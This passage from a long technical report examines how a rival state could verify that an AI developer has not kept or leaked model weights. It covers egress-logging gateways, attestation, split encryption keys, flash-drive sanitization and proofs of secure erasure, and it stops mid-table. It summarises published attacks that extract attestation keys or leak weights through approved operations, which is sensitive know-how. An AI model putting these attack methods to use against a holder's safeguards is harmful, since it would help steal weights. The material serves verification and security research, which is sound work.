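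Weights may also be stored where the egress cap does not apply. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Rinberg and colleagues mention developers who use valid credentials to copy checkpoints to outside storage, and backup services that hold encrypted copies. If an encrypted backup is already outside, a thief only needs to extract its 32-byte key, which is too small for any practical egress limit to stop.

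Even a complete network log does not cover these routes. It also cannot show transfers made before logging began, or whether a customer is using the model's ordinary answers to train an imitation of it.

A dishonest holder creates a further problem because it runs the logging equipment. The system that Rinberg and colleagues propose depends on accurate logs, a trustworthy verification server, and seeds and samples that the attacker cannot influence. A company defending itself against an intruder can reasonably aim to meet these conditions, but in a dispute between states, the holder could log one answer and send another, or leave a cable out of the records. The method also offers no protection if the model is designed to output its own weights, since a correct rerun would produce the same output. A verifier would therefore have to examine the declared model as well as its traffic.

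### What a foreign verifier would have to install

The verifier would need its own record of the traffic, but the holder would not let a rival read its research or its customers' messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that records the traffic without revealing it. The gateway is meant to expose undeclared computing work, but it could also support a claim of non-transfer.

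The gateway sits on every cable between the computing cluster and the outside world. It calculates hashes of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the holder stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data they were calculated from. The holder has to send that data to a separate facility, which checks it against the hashes without showing it to the verifier. Storage should not be a serious obstacle, because a year of traffic at 1 TB a day is 365 TB, which would fit on two of the 246 TB drives described earlier.

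Hashes alone cannot rule out data hidden in the timing of messages or in the technical fields that computers attach to them. The gateway therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields, some of which need random values for security. Either side could hide data in values it chose alone, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the holder commits to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the combined value has a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chooses at random.

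The holder also needs assurance that the gateway is not leaking its secrets. A passive optical splitter gives the holder a copy of the light traveling to the verifier, so the holder can check that only the expected hashes are leaving. The two sides therefore don't have to agree on a chip they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

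A verifier with this equipment could also set a tighter limit by counting tokens instead of bytes. Chatbot services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. One terabyte of such traffic contains about five billion tokens, which can carry at most 10 GB at 16 bits each. If inspectors confirmed that the formatting followed fixed rules, moving a 1 TB model would take at least 100 days, even if the verifier reran no answers.

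Checking the answers themselves requires computers that both sides accept. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating randomly chosen calculations on several different trusted systems, so that the result does not depend on any single one. The verifier would have to confirm that these computers had the declared model, and the holder would have to be sure that the computers could not leak it.

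The gateway is useful only if there is no way around it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the data center and do not try to solve that problem. For a claim about weights, the verifier would need to:

- inspect the building for undeclared cables and radio transmitters, and repeat the inspection after any construction work;
- put its own staff or sealed cameras at every door, and search people and equipment on the way out;
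- record every storage device that enters or leaves, including failed drives and approved transfers between sites;
- install the same equipment at every other site with a copy, such as the place where the holder keeps its backups.

As with custody records, the verifier would have to start limiting and logging what leaves the data center before training produced the first checkpoint. It is too late to do this for the trillion-weight model, but it could still be done for the state's next model.

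## Encrypted weights locked to hardware, and who holds the keys

A holder can encrypt the weights and guard only the key, instead of limiting how much data leaves a building. A 32-byte key is too small for an egress limit to stop, and a person could carry one out on a slip of paper. The key is safe only if no person or ordinary computer ever has it, so it has to stay inside the chips that run the model.

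### How a chip obtains the key

A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor, is meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. It encrypts what the processor writes to main memory and stops other software from reading it. Current server versions include Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both of which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). NVIDIA's AI chips have a matching feature called Confidential Computing.

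Before a key service sends the key to a machine, it needs evidence that the machine has this protection and is running the right program. The evidence comes from attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what software it is running and in what state. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the signing key derives from a secret built into the machine, and that the manufacturer vouches for it with a chain of certificates. With K as the key to the weights, the steps are:

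1. The holder encrypts the weights with K inside protected hardware and stores only the encrypted file.
2. When a server starts, its processor computes a hash *m* of the software it loads.
3. The protected program creates a private key and a matching public key P. The key service sends it a random number *r*, and the processor signs a report containing *m*, P and *r*.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for *m* on a list of approved programs, and confirms that *r* is the number it just sent, so the report can't be an old one.
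5. The service encrypts K with P and sends the result. Only the program with the matching private key can read it.
6. The chip decrypts the weights and runs the model. Its copy of K disappears when the power goes off, so the next start requires a new report.

A server with AI chips needs two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one from the Intel processor and one from the NVIDIA chip. The NVIDIA chip releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both reports pass.

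The reports are useful only if the programs on the approved list are safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, notes that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If an approved program can write the weights to an ordinary drive, the report will still pass. Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to read each program before it goes on the list.

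The key service also has to verify which machine it is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

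Running a model this way slows it somewhat. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that Blackwell chips could serve 13 to 27% less text, measured mostly in single test runs. The chips still calculated at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay came from moving data between the processor and the AI chip, and a one-line settings change recovered more than half of the loss in one test. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which builds software for this kind of computing.

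### What a stolen encrypted file is worth

A thief who takes the encrypted file without the key has only what looks like random numbers. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A computer that tried 10^18 keys per second would take about 2 × 10^51 years on average to find the right one.

But the thief can keep the file, and if K leaks even ten years later, every encrypted copy becomes readable. A thief who also recorded the message in step 5 might one day recover K from it with a large quantum computer, unless the key service used encryption designed to resist one. A holder should therefore still report the theft of an encrypted file, although it is much less urgent than the loss of readable weights.

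### Splitting the key between rivals

If the holder runs the key service, the rival gains nothing from the arrangement, because the holder can release the key whenever it likes. The two sides can split the key so that several parties must agree to release it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In the version that requires two parties, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets a different point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

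Suppose the key is 11 and the secret slope is 5. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so that the shares give no hint of the key's size:

f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The state that made the model gets f(1) = 16, its rival gets f(2) = 4 and a neutral body gets f(3) = 9. The two states can combine their shares to find the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Subtracting the slope from 16 gives the key, 11. Either state can also recover the key by combining its share with the neutral body's. Real systems use a number of at least 256 bits in place of 17.

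| Parties that agree | Can they unlock the weights? | Party that cannot stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | No | None |
| Holder and rival | Yes | Neutral body |
| Holder and neutral body | Yes | Rival |
| Rival and neutral body | Yes, if they have the encrypted file and an approved chip | Holder |

When the key is split among the holder, a rival and a neutral body so that any two of the three shares can restore it, no party can use the model or block its use alone. Blocking takes two parties. The key survives the loss of one share, so if the holder destroys its own, the rival and the neutral body can still restore the key. In general, when any *t* of *n* shares are enough, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 parties to block use, and the key survives the loss of *n* − *t* shares.

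Either state may dislike this. A rival that wants a veto would prefer a two-of-two split between the states. Each could then block the other, but losing either share would make the weights unreadable. The holder may worry that the other two key holders will steal the encrypted file and unlock it together. It could guard against that by adding a second layer of encryption with a key that only it has. This would also let it block use of the model without the agreement of the others.

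The parties must never put the key together on an ordinary computer, because whoever controls that computer would have the whole key. Each party should encrypt its share as in step 5 and send it to the attested chip, which combines the shares. The parties must also create the key jointly inside protected hardware, because a holder that generated it alone could keep a copy of the whole key after splitting it. The rival cannot withdraw its approval once a chip has the key, so the approved program could erase the key every 24 hours unless two parties renew their consent.

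In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize sensitive operations on covered models and the keys that protect them, and suggest enforcing this by splitting the secret. At least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. Both work for the holder, so an outside verifier gains no control. Where a verification system can also switch off a country's chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve a shutdown, to prevent abuse.

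### Training inside the protected hardware

Encrypted weights locked to hardware can support a custody claim if nobody ever made a readable copy outside the hardware, the key cannot leave the chips, and both sides trust the company that made the chips. A state that owns the building and the chips could break each condition.

The trillion-weight model already fails the first one because engineers trained it on unprotected chips. For its next model, the state would have to start training inside protected hardware, from the random initial weights, and save every checkpoint in encrypted form.

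Current products were not built to protect a large training run, which uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Every chip and cable has to be protected. Yin and Wang ran protected groups of Blackwell chips within a single server, where each group can have up to eight chips. They left the networks that join servers into a cluster to future work. Even inside the server, a program on the unprotected host controls the switches between chips. The attestation report does not include that program or its settings, so a verifier could not confirm where the data was going.

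A dishonest state could also use approved software to get the weights out. Suppose one approved operation multiplies a table of weights by an input and another sends out the result. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the result is the first column of the table, and moving the 1 along gives the other columns. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. One possible remedy they describe is to attest the order of a chip's tasks as well as the tasks themselves, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. Another is for a company to run only large combined operations that it has checked for leaks, both singly and together.

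The state could also use the same code and data to train a second copy on unprotected chips. That would cost as much as the first run, but it would not appear in the attestation records.

### Keeping the key in the chip

The published evidence is worst for the second condition. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the trusted execution environment of the host processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that the company that runs the software on a cloud server usually also owns the hardware. AMD's design guards against that company's software but relies on the company not to tamper with the machine, which a state checking on a rival can't do.

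Researchers have shown that such tampering is cheap. All four attacks in the table use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Year | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Got into protected memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key |
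| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys and passed NVIDIA's check without protection |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Altered protected memory and forged attestation on Intel |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard can carry it out without leaving a trace. WireTap only monitors memory traffic, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the parts for it are available secondhand.

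The WireTap team then extended its method to DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). They built their equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer who sees an encrypted value twice at that address knows that the data was the same both times.

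That is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret one-time number *u* and uses its digits to look up entries in a small table. Chuang and colleagues recorded what each entry looked like when encrypted and then watched which ones the processor read. If a table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. In this type of signature, anyone who knows *u* can then calculate the private key:

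private key = (s · u − h) / r (mod q)

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, and *q* is a fixed public number. A single signature was enough to recover the key, and with it Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any program on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another machine as their own. A key service that followed the six steps above would then send K to a machine with no protection.

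They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key, and obtained that key by extracting one machine's private key. A holder that unlocks its model with the same K on every server has the same weakness, because opening one server would be enough to get K.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write and blocks the error signal that would alert the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the processor does not check whether memory is current. On Intel's TDX, they used this to run their own virtual machine and replace the hash of its software with the hash of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then put the false hash in a valid report.

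An attacker must control the machine's software and visit the server once to install the board, which takes minutes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, while this board runs at full speed. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-center insiders, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities as ways to reach a server. A state that owns the data center already has physical access to its servers.

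The manufacturers do not dispute the 2025 results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so an update could not repair them. An older version of Intel's technology, for personal computers, did encrypt the same data differently each time. It protected at most 512 megabytes, about a four-thousandth of the trillion-weight model, and Sakurai writes that Intel dropped it partly because it was slow. As of 2026, he considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

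Some attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes a way to break AMD's SEV-SNP by diverting the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The attacker can then read protected virtual machines and forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* shows how privileged software can recover protected data from an AMD processor's cache. Software flaws are easier to deal with when the manufacturer can issue an update, because a key service can then refuse to give keys to any machine whose attestation report lists an older version.

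Several proposals try to compensate for the lack of physical protection by proving who manages a machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show who has physical access to the hardware, and it combines the chip's report with a second report backed by the cloud company. In Sakurai's system, an organization signs the unique number of every processor it manages, and the key service accepts reports only from those processors. The check adds about five milliseconds.

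Both proposals assume that the organization vouching for the machine will not attack it, so neither works if that organization is the dishonest holder. They could work if a neutral body kept the list and guarded the machines itself. Security would then depend mostly on the guards, but they would have a much smaller area to protect than everywhere an encrypted file might be.

### Trusting the maker

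Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. According to Sakurai, the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret behind it, so it could sign a report for an unprotected machine. If the United States were the holder, China would have to consider whether Washington could compel a manufacturer to do this. If China were the holder and used American chips, it would worry about a hidden function that leaked its keys. If the chips were Chinese, the United States would have both concerns instead.

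Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for features built into AI chips. They want published security designs that both sides can examine, and a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design. Both are still research problems. Scanning a random sample of chips would probably miss a single altered one, which may be all a cheat needs to obtain K.

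### Encryption across a whole rack

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection from a single server to a rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data connection across 72 AI chips, 36 processors and the network that joins them. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. Each AI chip has 288 GB of memory, so a rack has about 20.7 TB, far more than the trillion-weight model needs to run at 16 bits.

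This should make it much harder to steal weights by tapping the cables inside the rack. StorageReview describes the data as encrypted in transit, but encryption alone would not stop an attack like DDRop, which works by discarding encrypted data. The chip also needs the weights in readable form to calculate with them. Yin and Wang explain that in the Blackwell generation, access controls, not encryption, protect the AI chip's own memory. That memory sits in the same package as the chip, where an interposer is far harder to fit than beside a removable memory module, but a state with a good laboratory has other tools besides interposers. For a large training run, the protection would also have to extend across many racks.

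### Enclosures that erase the key

Another defense against physical attacks is to build the machine so that opening it destroys the data inside. Banks have long kept keys in devices built this way. A fine mesh of wires surrounds the circuits, and a battery powers the memory that stores the key. Drilling or cutting through the mesh breaks a wire, which makes the device erase the key at once.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar arrangement for AI chips, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure governance processor next to the AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory for later checks or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. An enclosure around both destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit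 it to existing chips.

Protection built into the AI chip itself would take longer. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the computing cores and for the memory where data is unencrypted, and write that such features take years to develop. AI companies have to ask chipmakers for them early in the design of a new chip. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof server enclosures also still have to be designed and manufactured, and expect that states can get around both kinds of device until there is substantial progress.

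Some smaller chips already have this kind of protection. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes AMD's November 2026 announcement of tamper-resistant Versal chips, which belong to a series for equipment outside data centers. A data-center accelerator is harder to protect because it can give off more than 1,000 watts of heat, so coolant pipes and thick power cables have to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for a probe.

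The holder could also spend years buying spare units and opening them until it found a method that did not trigger the erasure. To make this difficult, the verifier would need to number every enclosure, limit how many the holder can get, and investigate each one that fails. Some would fail by accident, for example when a battery died. A two-of-three key makes those failures tolerable because the key can be recovered without the chip's copy. The rival and the neutral body could examine the broken enclosure and send their shares to a replacement only if they found no sign of tampering.

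## Erasing storage media and destroying keys

When an enclosure erases its key, the encrypted weights stay on the drives, but nobody can read them. A holder that has promised to delete a model can destroy the key deliberately or erase the drives. Companies and governments routinely do both when they get rid of old equipment. Neither method rules out a copy on another device.

### Clear, purge and destroy

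The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Revision 2 of its guidance on erasing storage in September 2025. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitization as making access to the data on a device infeasible "for a given level of effort". Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the public draft of July 2025, describe three grades:

| Grade | What the holder does | Whom it should stop | Reusable afterwards? |
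|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the space a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone who uses the normal connection and no special tools | Yes |
| Purge | Runs the device's built-in erase commands, destroys its encryption key, or demagnetizes an older magnetic drive | A laboratory with the most advanced techniques | Usually |
| Destroy | Melts, burns, dissolves, grinds or shreds the device | The same laboratory | No |

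The guidelines are meant for organizations that want to stop a drive's next owner from reading its data. Under a deletion pledge, the party most likely to recover the data is the holder itself, which may still have the drive and, if it is a state, a well-equipped laboratory. Clearing is therefore too weak, and purging is enough only if the verifier can confirm that it worked.

The draft advises against overwriting a drive many times, which some organizations used to do with as many as 39 passes, because the extra passes add very little protection. It also advises against shredding and grinding for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much data in a small area. A 2 TB microSD card holds about 12 GB per square millimeter, so a fragment 2 mm on each side could contain 48 GB. Reading such a fragment would be extremely difficult, but melting the card makes it impossible.

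NIST no longer gives instructions for each type of device, except for destroying keys. It refers readers to IEEE 2883, a standard for sanitizing storage, to National Security Agency specifications, or to any other standard the organization approves. A treaty would have to remove that last option, or the holder could approve a weak standard of its own. Storage rented from a cloud company is harder to deal with because the customer cannot reach the physical drives. SNIA's *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), a presentation from a storage industry association, lists the IEEE guidance for cloud storage as still in development.

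### What a certificate covers

The draft distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes whether the erasing procedure finished properly, usually from the tool's status and error messages. Validation is the decision that the data is beyond recovery, given those results, the type of device and the sensitivity of the data. Neither normally involves reading the device afterwards, since Chandramouli and Hibbard consider detailed sampling unnecessary unless the organization requires it.

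The organization then completes a certificate for each device, recording the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. Listing any backups of the data is optional, although they would be the most important entry for a deletion pledge.

Even perfect certificates cover only the devices that reached the person erasing them. The draft warns that if an organization loses track of devices before that point, its records show that it sanitized certain devices but not that it sanitized all of them. The draft also assumes that the organization already knows where its sensitive information is, and treats finding it as a separate task. In the terms used for declarations, certificates help establish correctness but not completeness.

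The industry has not settled how much evidence is enough to prove that even one device has been sanitized. SNIA's slides for a January 2026 webinar, whose presenters included Chandramouli and Hibbard, list "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" as an open question.

### What an overwrite misses on a flash drive

Flash memory can't overwrite data in place. It has to erase a whole block of cells before writing to any of them again, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. The drive's controller therefore writes new data to empty cells, marks the old cells as free and erases them later. For this, manufacturers include spare cells that the user cannot address.

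Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900 GB. An engineer could overwrite all 900 GB and still leave up to 124 GB of older data in other cells. That is almost enough to hold the 144 GB version of the trillion-weight model. If the 246 TB data-center drive had the same proportion of spare cells, those cells could hold about 34 TB, or 16 complete copies of the model at 16 bits per weight.

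A drive's built-in erase command can reach the spare cells, but the user has to trust the manufacturer to have implemented it properly. According to the draft, users may find it difficult or impossible to know for sure what the command does. A dishonest state could also install firmware that reports success without erasing anything, so its rival would have good reason to insist on melting the drives.

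Deleting one model from a drive that also contains other files is even less reliable. The built-in erase commands usually work only on the whole device, so the holder has to use ordinary overwriting, which can't reach every area where fragments of the weights may be stored.

### Destroying the key

Crypto-shredding, which the standards call cryptographic erase, avoids most of this work. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with an internal key. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second and makes the whole drive unreadable, whereas overwriting a large drive takes hours. Crypto-shredding can also purge data on rented storage, where the draft says it may be the only workable method.

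Several conditions have to hold:

- The drive encrypted all the data before storing it. If the holder switched encryption on later, readable data may remain in old cells.
- The holder knows where the key is and can erase that location properly.
- The holder erases every copy of the key, including backups.
- If the holder instead erases an outer key that encrypts the drive's key, this outer layer is strong enough too.

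A large model may also be encrypted with more than one key. According to SNIA, the 2025 version of the usual encryption standard for drives recommends encrypting at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) with a single key and forbids encrypting more than 256 tebibytes. Under the recommendation, the 2 TB file would need two keys, and the holder would have to erase both.

Keys kept outside the drive are the hardest to account for. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that anyone with a backup of the key could later recover the data. They say an organization should rely on the method only if it is highly confident about how and where it kept such copies. The final version clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable", in the words of NIST's announcement. A company can judge its own key storage, but a rival state would have to rely on the holder's confidence in that storage.

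A drive's report that it has erased the key isn't conclusive either. The draft includes a sample of the statement a manufacturer might publish, written for a hypothetical drive. If that drive finds a defect where it stored the key, it tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked.

### Thirty-two bytes are easier to copy than a terabyte

Destroying a 32-byte encryption key, known as crypto-shredding, can make a terabyte of encrypted data unreadable, but the key is much easier to copy than the data. Bitcoin owners commonly write down 32-byte secrets as 24 ordinary words, which a person can memorize and carry past any search. If people have had access to the key, verifiers must determine whether a hidden copy of it exists, which is harder than determining whether a hidden copy of the weights exists.

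What the destruction of a key achieves depends on where the key was created and what it encrypted:

| Key | Effect of destroying the known copy |
|---|---|
| Created inside one self-encrypting drive | That drive becomes unreadable. Files copied from it earlier stay readable, because the drive decrypted them first |
| Created by ordinary software, with possible backups | The encrypted files become unreadable only if no backup of the key survives |
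| Created inside protected hardware that it cannot leave, for weights that were never readable outside | Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including stolen and forgotten ones |

Only the case in the last row supports a claim about copies that nobody can find. That case requires the same conditions as training inside protected hardware, and the trillion-weight model does not meet them.

If a future model did meet these conditions, splitting the key would give the rival unusually good evidence of deletion. Suppose restoring the key requires both states' shares. Once the chips have erased their working copies of the key, the rival can destroy its own share and know that the model is gone, without relying on the holder's claims about the other share. With a two-of-three split, the rival would also need the neutral body to destroy its share.

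### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure, which fills a device's memory so that nothing else fits, lets a verifier check the device without trusting its own report. Researchers developed the method to remove malicious software from small connected devices. A simple version works like this:

1. The verifier establishes how much memory the device has and cuts it off from other devices.
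2. The verifier sends enough random data to fill that memory. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can store all of it only by overwriting everything else.
3. The verifier asks for one randomly chosen block of the data and starts a clock.
4. If the right block arrives in time, the verifier repeats the request with other blocks. One wrong or late answer means failure.

In the first such protocol, which Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik published in 2010, the device instead returns a single hash of all the data. The last part of the random data is the key for the hash, so the device can't start calculating early and throw the data away as it arrives.

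Suppose a device with 1 TB of memory tries to keep 50 GB, the size of a 100-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. It has room for only 950 GB of the random data, so it can answer 95% of requests. If M is the memory, k the amount it secretly keeps and r the number of requests, its chance of passing is about:

P(pass) = (1 − k/M)^r

After ten requests the device still has a 60% chance of passing. After 135 it has less than one chance in 1,000. The number of requests needed rises quickly as the hidden data gets smaller:

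| Data hidden on the 1 TB device | Requests needed to catch it 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|
| 500 GB, the trillion-weight model at 4 bits | 10 |
| 50 GB | 135 |
| 12.5 GB, the trillion-weight model at 0.1 bits | 550 |
| 32 bytes, an encryption key | About 216 billion |

The test therefore works well for finding weights but is useless for keys. A hash of the entire memory would be more sensitive, but the program that runs the test needs some memory of its own, and a key could fit in a tiny part of that memory.

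This method works only if the verifier knows the device's true capacity and the device gets no outside help. If the device has an extra 50 GB that the verifier doesn't know about, it can store all the random data and keep the model. If it can reach another computer, it can send the random data there and forward the verifier's requests to it.

### Allowing for a distant helper

Cutting a device off completely may require jamming its radio signals or putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, require only that any helper be far away. Their model gives the helper unlimited memory and computing power, and lets it reload the device's memory between requests. But the time limit on each request is too short for a message to travel to the helper and back, so the device has to answer from its own memory. In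 their example, a device with 100 KB of memory that tries to keep 6 KB of malicious software has at most about one chance in 1,000 of passing 112 requests.

They also designed protocols that do not require sending so much data. The verifier sends a short seed, and the device calculates the contents of its memory from it. This would be easy to cheat if the device could quickly recalculate any block it had deleted. The protocol prevents that by making the blocks depend on one another:

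label(v) = h(v, label(v₁), …, label(v_d))

Here *h* is a hash function, and v₁ to v_d are earlier points in a network that the protocol specifies. If the device deletes some labels, it must compute a long chain of hashes to restore them, so it misses the deadline. Bursuc and colleagues proved that deleting labels always leaves enough of these long chains to expose the device.

They note that such a proof, unlike a data-erasure tool, does not guard against advanced forensic recovery. A holder with a good laboratory might still find traces of the old data, so a verifier would also need the storage media to be purged or destroyed.

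### Measured times on small devices

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three inexpensive Texas Instruments microcontrollers. The verifier was a laptop about a meter away, connected over Bluetooth. The seven included the protocols already described and two earlier ones that also start from a seed, one by Stefan Dziembowski and colleagues and one by Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias. The table gives total times on two of the devices, using the fastest hash function for each.

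| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Allows for a distant helper | 2 KB on the F5529 | 8 KB on the CC2652 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All | No | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | All | No | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | At least 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, seed | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
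| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter seed version | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

The best protocol depended on the device. Sending random data worked well on the F5529, which calculates slowly. Starting from a seed was faster on the CC2652, which has a built-in hash accelerator but a slower Bluetooth exchange. The 90% figure comes from 71 timed requests. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds, which Gil-Pons and colleagues considered inefficient on such devices.

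The experiments erased only a fixed area of at most 8 KB, because erasing more of the memory risked overwriting the program running the test. One terabyte is 125 million times as much as 8 KB, so these times are little help in estimating how long a data center would take.

### From a microcontroller to a data center

The number of requests would not be an obstacle. Suppose a site has 1,000 drives of 246 TB each and hides a single 500 GB copy, about two millionths of the total. A 99.9% chance of catching it would take about 3.4 million requests, or 3,400 per drive. A flash drive typically needs about 100 microseconds to find a block, so it could answer all 3,400 in less than a second.

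Filling the drives would take much longer, nearly seven hours at 10 GB per second per drive, and would consume 10 TB of random data per second across the site. The verifier could produce this data with its own generators inside the building and keep only their secret seeds, which it would later use to recreate the blocks it wanted to check.

If the drives' own computers were given the seed, the verifier wouldn't have to supply the data, but much more calculation would be needed. By Bursuc and colleagues' formula, their main seed protocol needs about 87 trillion hashes for 1 TB with 32-byte blocks, which would take about a day on a server that computes a billion hashes per second. The lighter version would take about 26 minutes, but its guarantee assumes that a cheat can't compute 16 hashes in a row before the deadline. A modern processor can do that in a few microseconds, far less time than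 an honest flash drive needs to find the block. Longer chains would fix this but require more hashing.

The test's assumptions are harder to meet than its workload. Light travels 30 km in 100 microseconds, so a helper with the data in faster memory could answer in time from up to 15 km away. In a data center, the nearest helper is the next drive in the rack. The verifier would have to cut every outside connection and fill every device on the site at the same time. If it filled them in turn, the holder could move the weights from drives awaiting the test to drives that had already passed.

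Flash drives also don't meet the requirement of known capacity. The 1,024 GB drive would accept 900 GB of random data and answer every request correctly while 124 GB of old data remained in its spare cells. A dishonest holder could order drives with twice the capacity on their labels. To detect this, the verifier would have to open a sample of the drives and identify their memory chips.

Proofs of secure erasure seem better suited to a few computers that both sides have inspected. For example, MIRI suggests rerunning randomly chosen calculations on several trusted systems. This would put the holder's weights on those systems, and the holder would want evidence afterwards that no copy remained on them. Even on such computers, switching off the power is enough to clear ordinary working memory, so the proof is useful mainly for storage that the two sides want to keep using.

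### What an erased site proves

Destroying the drives at the two data centers with the ten declared copies is more convincing than testing them. It also keeps the holder's other secrets safe, because inspectors never need to read the drives. But it is expensive, and SNIA reports that many organizations are becoming less willing to destroy equipment.

The inspectors would first stop all data and equipment from leaving the site. They would then list every device that can store data, including spare parts, failed drives awaiting disposal and the small drives inside servers, and compare the list with purchase records and earlier seals. Without that comparison, the holder could hand over blank drives and keep the ones containing the weights. The inspectors would then watch the devices being melted. If they had found every device, they could report that the site contained no copy of the weights.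 If they kept guarding the entrances and cables, they could also report whether anyone had brought a large file back in.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the state has hidden one extra copy, and a one-in-five chance that any such copy is at one of these two sites. Perfectly erasing both sites lowers the chance that a hidden copy survives from 30% to 24%. The actual reduction may be smaller, because a state that knew the inspectors were coming would have put the copy somewhere else.

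## Sworn statements, deletion certificates and witnesses

If the state hid a copy of its trillion-weight model outside the declared sites, the person who hid it knows where it is. A verifier can ask the people involved to swear that no copy remains, and can protect and reward anyone who reports one. Regulators and courts already rely on written assurances when they make a company delete models or training files.

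### What regulators and courts accept as proof

The table covers three orders by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company that deleted its models after an FTC case against someone else, and a copyright settlement.

| Case | What had to go | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models and algorithms developed with users' biometric data | 90 days | Written statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
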